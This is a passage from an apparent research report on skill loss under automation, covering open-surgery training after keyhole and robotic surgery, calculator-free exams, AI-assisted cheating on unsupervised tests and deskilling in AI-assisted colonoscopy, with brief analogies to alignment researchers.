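| Groin hernia repair | 46.3 | 40.1 (keyhole) |
| Repair of a bulging abdominal aorta | 1.0 | 2.7 (through an artery) |

Residents still open the abdomen regularly, mostly to operate on the bowel, so they learn to make the incision and to handle and stitch tissue. They rarely do open surgery around the gallbladder or on the largest arteries. They averaged 8.4 open gallbladder removals, only 2.8 of them in the senior role of chief resident, and less than one open exploration of the main bile duct.

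The total number of operations does not show this loss. Drake, Aarabi and colleagues (2017), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) Surgery Resident Operative Logs*, analysed the logs of 24,432 residents who graduated between 1990 and 2013. Residents averaged 949 major operations just before a limit on working hours came in, and those who trained entirely under the limit averaged 946. Over the same two decades, open repairs of the abdominal aorta fell from about 10 per resident in the mid-1990s to fewer than two, and operations for injuries fell from 72.5 to 29.1. Keyhole surgery explains only part of this decline, because doctors also now treat many injuries without operating and some operations have moved to specialists.

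According to *Failing to prepare*, gallbladder removals per resident rose from an average of 123.9 in 2012 to 143 by 2023, but the number that included an X-ray of the bile ducts, which shows the surgeon where the ducts run, fell from 25.1 to 21.6. In gynaecology, *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* reports that between 2018 and 2024 the number of hysterectomies per resident held steady while the number of open ones declined.

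Robotic surgery is now displacing keyhole surgery. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* reports that the robotic share of small-incision groin hernia repairs at one US health system rose from 8.7% in 2017 to 66% in 2024, and that 62% of surgeons there used only one approach. A surgeon who can repair a hernia only with a robot will struggle at a hospital without one. Robotic surgery may also be quicker to learn. *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in the Era of Robotics* puts the learning curve at 20 to 40 cases for robotic rectal surgery and 50 to 100 for keyhole bowel surgery, which gives trainees a good reason to skip the harder keyhole technique.

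### How often surgeons convert

Recent conversion rates vary widely with the patients.

| Patients | Keyhole operations converted | Robotic operations converted |
|---|---|---|
| Planned operations at many US hospitals, 2020–2022 | 1.22% | 0.58% |
| Those with sepsis or a blocked duct | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| All patients at one Los Angeles veterans' hospital, 2013–2025 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Those with an acutely inflamed gallbladder | 23.8% | 0% |

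The first two rows come from *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy* (Abou Assali, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied 116,771 planned operations. Men had 2.6 times the odds of conversion that women had, and people over 65 had more than five times the odds of those under 35. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robots, supplied the data and employs some of the co-authors. Hospitals chose whether to contribute. Patients still had better results with the robot in the adjusted comparison, but the adjustment could not account for everything that leads a surgeon to choose one method over another.

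The last two rows come from Huy's group, who compared 636 operations before, during and after their hospital's switch to robots. The surgeons had no conversions to open surgery in 285 robotic operations and no longer planned any operation as open. Three of the four surgeons were new to the robot. The surgeons also helped one another with difficult cases, which may explain part of the result. Zero conversions in 285 operations is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

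Some of the evidence on robotic surgery is unfavourable. Huy's group cites a 2023 study by Kalata and colleagues in which bile duct injuries were about three times as common with robotic surgery as with keyhole surgery. They think surgeons' early inexperience explains this.

At these rates, surgeons go years between conversions. A surgeon who removes 35 gallbladders a year and converts 1.22% of them will convert about once every two years, or about once every five years at the robotic rate. The four surgeons in Los Angeles now do about 50 operations a year between them, so if their true rate is 1%, each will convert about once every eight years. By comparison, the skills of staff in the resuscitation trials declined within months.

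Fewer conversions are still good for patients. In Los Angeles, converted patients had more than three times the odds of a complication after adjustment for several risk factors, though some of that must reflect how difficult their operations were. If robots halve conversions, converted patients would have to fare about twice as badly before the total harm from conversions rose. A hospital therefore has no reason to do easy operations by open surgery to keep its surgeons in practice, and that practice has to come from somewhere other than ordinary patients.

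### Minimum case numbers

TTUHSC's *Surgery Residency Case Volume* explains that US surgical residents must log a minimum number of operations in each category before they may take the American Board of Surgery's qualifying examination. Programmes therefore take these minimums seriously.

The required minimums protect open surgery only weakly. Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025) lists the current minimums, and Drake's analysis lists the older ones.

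| Category | Older minimum | Minimum for the class of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All major operations | 750 | 850 |
| Basic keyhole operations | 60 | 100 |
| Complex keyhole operations | 25 | 75 |
| Operations for injuries | 10 | 10 |

The keyhole requirements rose sharply while the requirement for injuries, which surgeons usually treat by open surgery, stayed at 10. Residents must also do 85 operations on the gallbladder and bile ducts, but none has to be open. ACGME already requires five open chest operations, so it could write a similar rule for the gallbladder. Some programmes may not have enough patients who need open surgery to meet such a rule, and it would be wrong to give someone a larger wound to fill a quota.

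A case count is also a weak measure of competence. Since the 2011–12 academic year, two residents have been able to claim credit for different parts of the same operation. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, recommends clearly defined milestones for robotic skill instead of case counts, and the same argument applies to open surgery. The minimums apply only during training and include nothing like the pilot's 90-day landing rule, so a surgeon who logged eight open gallbladder removals as a resident can go a whole career without doing another.

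### Practice on bodies, animals and models

Courses on donated bodies, live animals and models let surgeons practise open technique without giving a patient a larger wound. The best-studied is Advanced Surgical Skills for Exposure in Trauma (ASSET), a one-day course that a committee of the American College of Surgeons developed because operations for injuries had become too rare to teach the skills. Participants use a cadaver to learn to reach the major blood vessels quickly, as they would need to with a patient who was bleeding to death.

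In *Performance of vascular exposure and fasciotomy among surgical residents*, Mackenzie, Garofalo and colleagues tested 40 residents on fresh cadavers before the course and again within four weeks after it. Thirty-eight returned for a third test 12 to 18 months later. The residents exposed arteries in the limbs and performed a fasciotomy, in which the surgeon cuts open the tight sheaths around the muscles of the lower leg to relieve dangerous pressure. Two trained evaluators scored each step. Ten experts in trauma surgery did the same tasks for comparison.

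The course raised the residents' average score on an overall index of readiness from 48 to 63, more than half of the way to the experts' average of 74. The residents averaged 64 at the last test, about 14 months after the course. Their errors fell from 60% to 19%. At the last test they made life-threatening errors no more often than the experts did, but with only ten experts, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

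Although the residents improved on average, five of the 40 did not improve at all. Only 16 residents and four of the ten experts fully opened all four muscle compartments in the leg, so one day of training did not fix a problem that specialists also have.

The study also compared the residents only with themselves and with experts, with no control group that went without the course. The residents were still in training and operating throughout the following year. When Mackenzie's team modelled the results, the experience residents had gained since the course predicted how well they kept the skill, but the time since the course did not. The course may have worked as well as it did because the residents went back to jobs where they could use the skill.

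A follow-up, *Cadaver-Based Trauma Procedural Skills Training* (Mackenzie, Bowyer and colleagues, 2018), supports that reading. It tested 35 practising surgeons about 30 months after the course and compared them with the 38 residents and the ten experts, who had taken it about 46 months earlier. The practising surgeons scored lowest on the blood-vessel procedures and made more critical errors than either other group. The experts did best, although they had taken the course longest ago. Again, experience with injured patients since the course mattered, rather than elapsed time. Surgeons who see many injuries may have been better to begin with, so this evidence has the same weakness as the link between practice and skill in pilots.

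In the follow-up, surgeons often made mistakes about where to cut. Those who took more than 20 minutes to control a vessel tended to have chosen the wrong skin landmarks and cut in the wrong place. Mackenzie's team suggests refreshing surgeons' knowledge of where to cut, including for experts who seldom treat injuries. This would be cheap, since surgeons can review landmarks without a cadaver, and it fits the finding that the thinking part of a skill fades before the manual part.

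Evidence for the other courses is weaker, because most of it consists of participants' opinions:

- Tugnoli, Ribaldi and colleagues (2006), in *Initial evaluation of the "Trauma surgery course"*, describe a two-day Italian course in which surgeons operated on pigs. They judged it by what the first 126 participants thought of it.
- *Validation of cadaver-based trauma surgery training for lifelong skill development* (2025) describes a Japanese cadaver course for 117 clinicians. Their confidence in 21 techniques rose and was still higher six months later, but nobody scored their technique.
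- *Emergency access to the subclavian vessels by non-thoracic surgeons* (2026) describes a course in which 100 participants, most of them residents, learned to reach the large vessels under the collarbone. On the first day, 46 were unsure whether they had looped the vein correctly, and in four cases they failed to close it off.

Asking surgeons how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Assessment of Anatomical Knowledge and Core Trauma Competency Vascular Skills*, Granite, Pugh and colleagues found that residents' confidence before the ASSET course did not match evaluators' ratings of them. Airline pilots similarly overrated their flying.

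Simulators have done more for keyhole surgery than for open surgery. According to *Open Surgical Simulation in the Minimally Invasive Era* (2025), the American Board of Surgery has built a keyhole simulation course into its curriculum, and US residency programmes have had to offer it since 2009. For open surgery, there is little evidence on how well simulation works or how to run it. The paper describes a programme that teaches residents to join two ends of bowel while coping with the awkward surroundings they would meet inside a patient. It cites surveys in which 40% of residents did not trust their surgical skills after five years of training.

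None of these evaluations measured outcomes for the surgeons' patients. The closest evidence is *Trauma Training Courses and Programs in Low- and Lower Middle-Income Countries*, a review of trauma courses in poorer countries. Of 45 studies, 32 found that participants' skills or knowledge improved. Only three objectively measured patients' deaths and complications before and after the courses, and two of those found no significant improvement. The courses covered trauma care in general more than open technique, but the results still show that better test scores don't guarantee better outcomes for patients.

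### A more experienced surgeon at the table

There is evidence from patients that supports mentoring, though it comes from keyhole surgery. *Learning curve and patient outcomes in gallstone surgery* uses the Swedish national register, which covers 139,010 gallbladder removals by 1,664 surgeons between 2006 and 2022. In surgeons' first 50 operations, 4.7% of patients had complications when the surgeon had a registered assistant, compared with 7.0% without one. The difference remained significant until surgeons had done about 250 operations. If the assistants caused the difference, they prevented one complication for every 43 assisted operations. The register data can't prove this, because surgeons working without an assistant may have differed in other ways, such as operating at night or in smaller hospitals.

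In the same data, surgeons went on improving for a long time, with average operating time falling from 111 minutes to 75 over the first 800 operations. Eight open gallbladder removals during training are very few by comparison, even allowing for what residents learn from other open operations.

For rare open operations, hospitals can assign two trainees to the same operation, which surgeons call double scrubbing. *General Surgery Trainee Cases Over Time* compared about 1,950 operations in 2009 with a similar number in 2018 and found that the share with two trainees rose from 19.6% to 26.8%, while open operations became less common. Both trainees see the anatomy and hear the decisions, but they share the hands-on work. Double scrubbing is therefore better for teaching the thinking part of the skill than the manual part, and no study has tested whether it produces surgeons who can convert to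 open surgery on their own.

### Surgeons who lost the skill and surgeons who never had it

Surgeons who did hundreds of open gallbladder removals before switching to keyhole surgery have lost some ability and need a refresher, but many younger surgeons never acquired the skill. In *Cause for concern*, Engels, Versolatto and colleagues (2020) reviewed ten years of injury operations at a Canadian trauma centre. The 35 residents who finished training in that time had been present at a median of five abdominal operations for injury. Only 14 had attended ten or more injury operations of any kind, and only ten had seen a surgeon explore an injured neck. These figures count attendance, so the residents may have performed even fewer operations themselves.

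Keyhole surgery spread from the late 1980s, so surgeons who finished training before then are now retired or close to it. Hospitals have been relying on them to rescue difficult operations, and the shortage of open surgery skills will become visible as they leave.

ASSET seems to help both groups, but in different ways. Residents who knew little learned the anatomy and the order of steps, though training on cadavers cannot give them experience with a bleeding patient. For practising surgeons, the follow-up could not show whether low scores meant that skills had faded or that they had never been strong, because it compared different groups of people rather than tracking each surgeon from the course onwards. To find out which problem it has, a hospital would need to test its surgeons when they arrive and again every few years.

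### Leaving open surgery to a few specialists

Hospitals could instead send difficult open operations to a few surgeons who do them often, rather than expect every surgeon to be good at them. *Through the scope, through the years* describes a centre that removes about 700 gallbladders a year. At a conversion rate of 1.22%, it would have eight or nine conversions to open surgery a year. If 20 surgeons shared them, each would do about one every two years. If three surgeons did them all, each would do nearly three a year, and could add planned open operations and cadaver practice.

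In Abou Assali's data, surgeons who removed more than 35 gallbladders a year had about 45% lower odds of converting to open surgery than those who removed fewer. But *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy* reports that the average surgeon in Sweden had removed only 24 in the preceding year, and the lowest quarter nine or fewer.

Referral works best when surgeons can foresee the difficulty. Age, sex, sepsis and a blocked duct all predict conversion to open surgery, so a hospital could book a 75-year-old man with a blocked duct on a day when an experienced open surgeon is working. It cannot plan this way for a patient whose artery tears during a routine operation at night. The surgeon at the table then has to open the abdomen and control the bleeding, even if someone else arrives later to finish. A sensible division of work would therefore require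 every surgeon to practise those first steps, perhaps on a cadaver every year or two, and leave the repair of bile ducts and large arteries to specialists.

Concentrating a skill in a few surgeons also speeds up its loss among the rest. Drake's group names specialisation as one reason general surgeons' experience has narrowed, along with new technology and changes in how doctors treat disease. John Potts and James Valentine, quoted in MDedge's *Vascular training general surgery residents continues downward trend*, found that general surgery residents' open operations on arteries declined over 15 years. They concluded that programmes could no longer rely on operating experience alone to teach the basics. The specialists also need successors, so a hospital that sends every conversion to three surgeons has to make sure trainees are in the room with them.

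An AI laboratory might consider the same arrangement, in which a few alignment researchers regularly design and code experiments by hand and are on call to help the others. This would cover fallback skill fairly well but verification skill less well, because researchers call for help only when they notice a problem. The specialists would therefore also have to check a sample of results that nobody has questioned.

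## Calculator-free examinations as a way to enforce practice

Navigators skip their daily star sights and pilots leave the autopilot on, partly because nobody checks. Schools can easily enforce practice by forbidding calculators in examinations, because pupils who want to do well then have to practise arithmetic without them.

### How a test without the tool leads to practice

A calculator-free exam gives pupils a reason to do their homework by hand and teachers a reason to set work suited to hand calculation. The school has to enforce the ban only during the exam, when an invigilator can keep calculators out of the hall, whereas a teacher cannot stop a pupil using one for homework.

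Banning a tool from an examination enforces practice only if the result matters to the candidates or their teachers, and if they know about the ban early enough to practise. The tool has to be unavailable during the examination, and the examination must be hard to pass without the practice. The annual licence check that Ebbatson's pilots had passed did not meet this last condition.

When a skill is no longer tested, schools may stop teaching it, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation. GPS and crowded timetables might have ended the teaching anyway, but without a test nobody had much reason to argue for keeping it.

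### England removes calculators from the tests at age 11

Until 2013, children in England sat three mathematics tests at the end of primary school. According to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer, one tested mental arithmetic, one allowed calculators and one did not. Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests* gives an example question from the calculator paper, asking how much Dev collected by selling 23 tickets at £2.75 each.

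In November 2012 Liz Truss (2012), then the education minister, announced that the government would ban calculators from these tests from 2014. The ban covered Levels 3 to 5, the range for most pupils. She expected it to change lessons too, saying that "we will reduce the dependency on them in the classroom". Because schools are judged on the results, teachers face more pressure than the eleven-year-olds who take the tests.

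The government based the ban on its own review, completed that June. Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012) reports the review's conclusion that schools should introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only to pupils who were secure in written and mental arithmetic. The government also pointed out that 98% of ten-year-olds in England were allowed calculators in mathematics lessons in 2007, compared with an international average of 46%. These figures come from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which asked teachers whether they permitted calculators, so they do not show how often pupils used them or whether they could manage without them.

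Full Fact also found no simple link between restricting calculators and doing well in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Hong Kong restricted them and ranked third, but Hungary and Slovenia also restricted them more than average and ranked 29th and 20th. New Zealand was among the least restrictive countries and ranked 13th. Teaching unions objected to the ban, and one union leader quoted in BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* called it "a retrograde step".

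The mathematics GCSE, which pupils in England take at 16, is less drastic. One of its three papers forbids calculators and the other two allow them, so pupils have to practise working with and without a calculator.

### What calculators do to arithmetic without them

The case for the ban assumes that pupils who use calculators become worse at working without them. Two meta-analyses, Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), have tested this. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) set out the results in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity. The table gives the difference between pupils taught with and without calculators, in standard deviations. A positive number favours the calculator group.

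| What researchers measured | Hembree and Dessart (79 studies in all) | Ellington (54 studies in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 (29 studies) | +0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33 studies) | +0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 (56 studies) | +0.20 (12 studies) |

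Pupils taught with calculators did clearly better than those taught without them when the test allowed calculators, and about the same when it did not. Most of the apparent gain in calculation therefore came from having the tool in the test, and a school that tested only with calculators would overestimate what its pupils could do without them. The results also do not show that teaching with calculators causes general harm.

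The two meta-analyses covered different studies, but their methods were not independent. Ellington's (2000) dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, which came before the 2003 article, followed a procedure that Hembree had devised.

Younger pupils were an exception. In seven studies, Grade 4 pupils (aged nine or ten) taught with calculators scored 0.15 standard deviations lower when tested without them, which would put the average pupil at about the 44th percentile of the comparison group. Two other findings in Hodgen's review agree with this result. In the 2007 TIMSS data, Year 5 pupils, who are the same age, did worse in countries with unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it, but Year 9 pupils did better. A five-year English study found lower attainment among primary pupils who used calculators on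 most days, but also among those who rarely used them. Neither comparison can show that calculators caused the difference.

The teaching in these studies limits what they show about skill loss. Hembree's 1984 dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the basis for the first meta-analysis, found that calculators improved pencil-and-paper skills in other grades when teachers used them alongside traditional instruction. Those pupils kept practising arithmetic by hand, so the result provides little evidence about pupils who stop practising because the calculator does the work, the situation that causes deskilling.

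In Calculator-Aware Number, an English project of the 1980s and 1990s, teachers gave pupils calculators throughout primary school, but also taught them mental methods and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up, these pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent than a control group. They also used calculators less often and did more arithmetic in their heads. Hodgen and colleagues conclude that how teachers use calculators matters more than whether pupils have them.

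### No good evidence on the effect of the ban itself

No study seems to have measured whether the 2014 ban changed what happened in classrooms in England or raised attainment. The closest is an experiment that Stacey (2014) describes in *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*. The National Foundation for Educational Research had developed a Year 5 test to be taken with calculators. It gave the test without calculators to a large representative sample and compared the results with those of pupils of similar ability who had taken it with calculators two years earlier.

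The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average. They did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions. Stacey took this as evidence that the fear of dependency was largely unfounded and that the ban might be a step backwards.

The result may instead be an early sign of the ban working. The second group probably sat the test after the government had announced the ban, so their teachers may already have been giving them more practice by hand. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it has no group whose teachers expected calculators to remain allowed.

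National scores don't settle whether the calculator ban helped. Tes' *Timss 2019* (2020) reports that England's ten-year-olds scored 10 points higher in 2019 than in 2015. Their score then fell four points to 552 in 2023, a statistically insignificant change. Tes notes that this was the first time the score had not risen between rounds of the study, so it had also been rising before the ban.

A new national curriculum also came in over the same period, between 2014 and 2016, according to the TIMSS 2019 Encyclopedia's *England*. WiredGov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012) says that the draft curriculum already delayed calculators until late primary school, for tasks such as converting 3/8 to 0.375. A teacher who stopped using calculators in 2014 could therefore have been following the curriculum, the test or both.

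### Supervised tests since generative AI

Chatbots can write essays and solve word problems, just as calculators can do sums. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some universities have returned to supervised assessment, with handwritten papers or oral examinations. Asking students how they work cannot replace supervision, because they may not admit to cheating. High school pupils report cheating with AI no more than they reported cheating before ChatGPT, while surveys designed to make honesty easier find that 20% to 34% of college students have used AI to cheat.

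Those figures come from *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which looked at behaviour instead. It used records from ALEKS, an online system for learning and testing mathematics, to compare word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on screen.

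Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change among Grade 5 pupils, who have less freedom to use a chatbot.

They then examined a test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some colleges supervise it in person and others let students take it unsupervised. The table shows how performance on word problems changed relative to graph problems over the same period.

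| | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | no detectable change | 12% shorter |
| Odds of a correct answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

If 60 in 100 students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, the change in supervised scores would lower that to about 53, and the change in unsupervised scores would raise it to about 74. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would think its new students were getting better at word problems.

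The estimate of the loss is imprecise because it rests on only 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from about 2% to 44%. The five co-authors, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, argue that only AI explains the opposite results in the two settings. The unsupervised rise is good evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but it does not establish why supervised scores fell. Weaker reading, for example, would also hurt word problems more than graph problems. AI is still the more likely explanation, since the fall followed ChatGPT's release and a randomised school trial with GPT-4 also supports it.

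Supervision revealed this loss but did not prevent it, which is a problem for the idea that examinations enforce practice. The test had real consequences for these students, yet they seem to have let a chatbot do some of the exercises that would have prepared them. Many may not have known, while they were studying, that they would face a supervised test, and others may have thought they were learning. Colleges that want the test to change how students study have to tell them about it well in advance, and probably need to give them an early supervised trial paper to show them what they cannot do.

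Using AI does not always make people perform worse without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI in a supervised room. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and still scored higher a week later, though by a smaller margin. The advantage lasted among those who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

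The two studies differ in what students did with the time they saved. In the experiment, a timed session, they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, while ALEKS students working at home could finish early. A week is a short interval for measuring retention, and the students who let AI write for them may have differed from the others in motivation or ability. Neither study compared handwritten or oral examinations with supervised tests on a computer, so they support supervision in general but not any particular format.

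### Passing once and staying able

Schools test whether pupils have acquired a skill, but professions need people to keep it for decades. England tests arithmetic without a calculator at ages 11 and 16, and most people never face such a test again. In the research on calculators, Hodgen and colleagues found that too few of Ellington's studies had retested pupils after a delay to show whether their skills lasted.

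Some professions use a calculator-free test at entry. A UK government press release, *New tougher tests for trainee teachers*, announced that from 2013 people would have to pass a mathematics test without a calculator before they could start training as teachers. Such a test shows that candidates can do the arithmetic when they take it, but gives them no reason to keep practising afterwards. An AI-free test at hiring would have the same weakness.

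A test has to be repeated to maintain a skill. But people who know the date can cram, pass, and let the skill fade until the next test, and skills last less well when people cram than when they space out their practice. Short, frequent tests would spread the practice out. The American Heart Association's quarterly resuscitation sessions are close to such tests, because staff practise and receive a score in the same few minutes. Tests on unannounced dates would also discourage cramming, though they would cost more to supervise and people would resent them.

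### Practising only what the test measures

In University of Oxford's *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn*, Terezinha Nunes, a professor of educational studies, objects that calculator-free tests would either neglect reasoning or demand less of it, because pupils need the time for sums. In the ticket question, for example, a pupil with a calculator only has to see that the answer is 23 × £2.75, while a pupil without one also has to work out that this is £63.25, and may lose the mark by multiplying badly despite understanding the problem. If the examiners choose easier problems to compensate, teachers will spend less time on hard ones, because candidates prepare for what they expect to be asked.

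A calculator-free paper also tests fallback skill much more directly than verification skill. A pupil who estimates that 23 tickets at about £3 each cost about £70 will notice a mistake if the calculator shows £632.50. According to Hodgen and colleagues, Kenneth Ruthven, who studied the Calculator-Aware Number project, supported teaching pupils to estimate and predict so that they can check a calculator. Doing sums by hand may help, since it gives pupils a feeling for the size of numbers. To be sure that pupils practised checking, examiners would have to test it by showing them finished calculations and asking which were wrong.

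By the same logic, an alignment laboratory that tested its researchers on writing code without AI would lead them to practise coding. To make them practise judging experiments, it would have to give them complete experiments, some with undisclosed faults, and score them on what they found. The GCSE's mix of calculator and non-calculator papers suggests setting two tests, one without AI and one in which candidates must decide whether to trust an AI system's work.

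## Whether doing part of the work without AI preserves skill

Rules and examinations can make people do some of their work without automation, but this preserves skill only if they do enough of it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. AI software can now analyse the video live and mark anything that looks like a polyp. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

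### AI on some days and not on others

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date of the examination, so doctors did not choose which patients got it.

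The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre so the doctors could get used to the software. Over roughly the next three months, the doctors did 734 examinations with AI and 648 without it, so they did 47% of them unaided.

In the three months before they started using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

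If AI caused the fall, then doing almost half of the work without it did not protect even very experienced doctors. These doctors got much more unaided practice than Ebbatson's airline pilots got from flying by hand.

The study can't show how quickly AI tools erode human abilities, although Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* presents it that way. Allocation by date makes the later examinations with and without AI roughly comparable. But the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from a non-randomised comparison of unaided examinations in two different periods. Anything else that changed at the four centres that winter could also have lowered the rate.

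### What else could explain the fall

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate because younger people have fewer adenomas. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall in detection remained. But a split at 60 is a coarse adjustment for age, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

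The centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel most carefully. Doctors in a hurry would miss more adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

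Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the published criticism and add an objection based on the other outcomes. The average number of adenomas found per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall significantly. They find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it is closer to supporting the main result than contradicting it. The result for advanced adenomas is more reassuring, since doctors found 0.062 before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are compatible with a change of almost half in either direction.

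The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest initial detection rate, which dropped by about 12 points from 39.7%. The two centres that began near 22% dropped much less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that better doctors may have more skill to lose, but they also accept that an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to come down by itself.

The table adds the examinations that doctors did with AI.

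| Period | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software | 28.4% of 795 | none |
| Three months after | 22.4% of 648 | 25.3% of 734 |

Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas less often than the same doctors had without it in the first, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case AI raised the detection rate by about three percentage points and the doctors lost no skill. The other is that the doctors got worse and AI made up only half the loss, which would mean that patients were no better off for its use. The study does not show which explanation is right.

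Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and they suggest it may also have affected trials of the software. Twenty randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points compared with doctors working unaided. If those doctors also used AI on other patients, their unaided work may have got worse, which would make the software look better than it is.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, this is the only study with direct evidence on how doctors' unaided performance changes after exposure to AI. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about the study, described it as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

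### Lost skill or a change of habit

Even if AI did cause the fall, skill decay is an odd explanation, because these doctors were examining patients unaided on many of their working days. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over nearly three decades.

Budzyń and colleagues instead propose a change in behaviour, in which doctors who are used to the software may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Their paper cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret that result as doctors waiting for the software to point something out rather than searching the whole picture.

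Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account, which they call skill reallocation, in another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong.

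What a practice rule should require depends on why doctors lose skill. If the cause is disuse, more unaided cases should help. If doctors have got into the habit of waiting for a marker on the screen, they will take that habit into unaided cases, and an extra AI-free day may not help much unless someone scores their work and shows them what they missed.

### When the software is taken away completely

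Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The doctors examined 5,013 patients, and the study measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

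| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their rate was still a little higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reasons for the visit. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed in any phase.

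The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI before their final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Norwegian study therefore does not test a rule under which people keep using AI and do part of the work without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill.

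The Norwegian result has other limits. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked or resisted it. Doctors who ignored the software would have no reason to lose skill. The study also can't rule out a fall in the experienced doctors' detection rate from 28% to about 23%, by the usual conversion from odds. It counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. Both results would make sense if AI use mainly makes doctors overlook small growths, though neither study was designed to test that.

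A third study comes closer to the Polish arrangement. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors with the highest detection rates improved faster when working without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal.

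The three-year study is reassuring about a steady mix of work with and without AI, but doctors also gain experience in that time. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this learning could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The Polish study covered a short period, which left little time for learning, but one unusual winter could have skewed its result.

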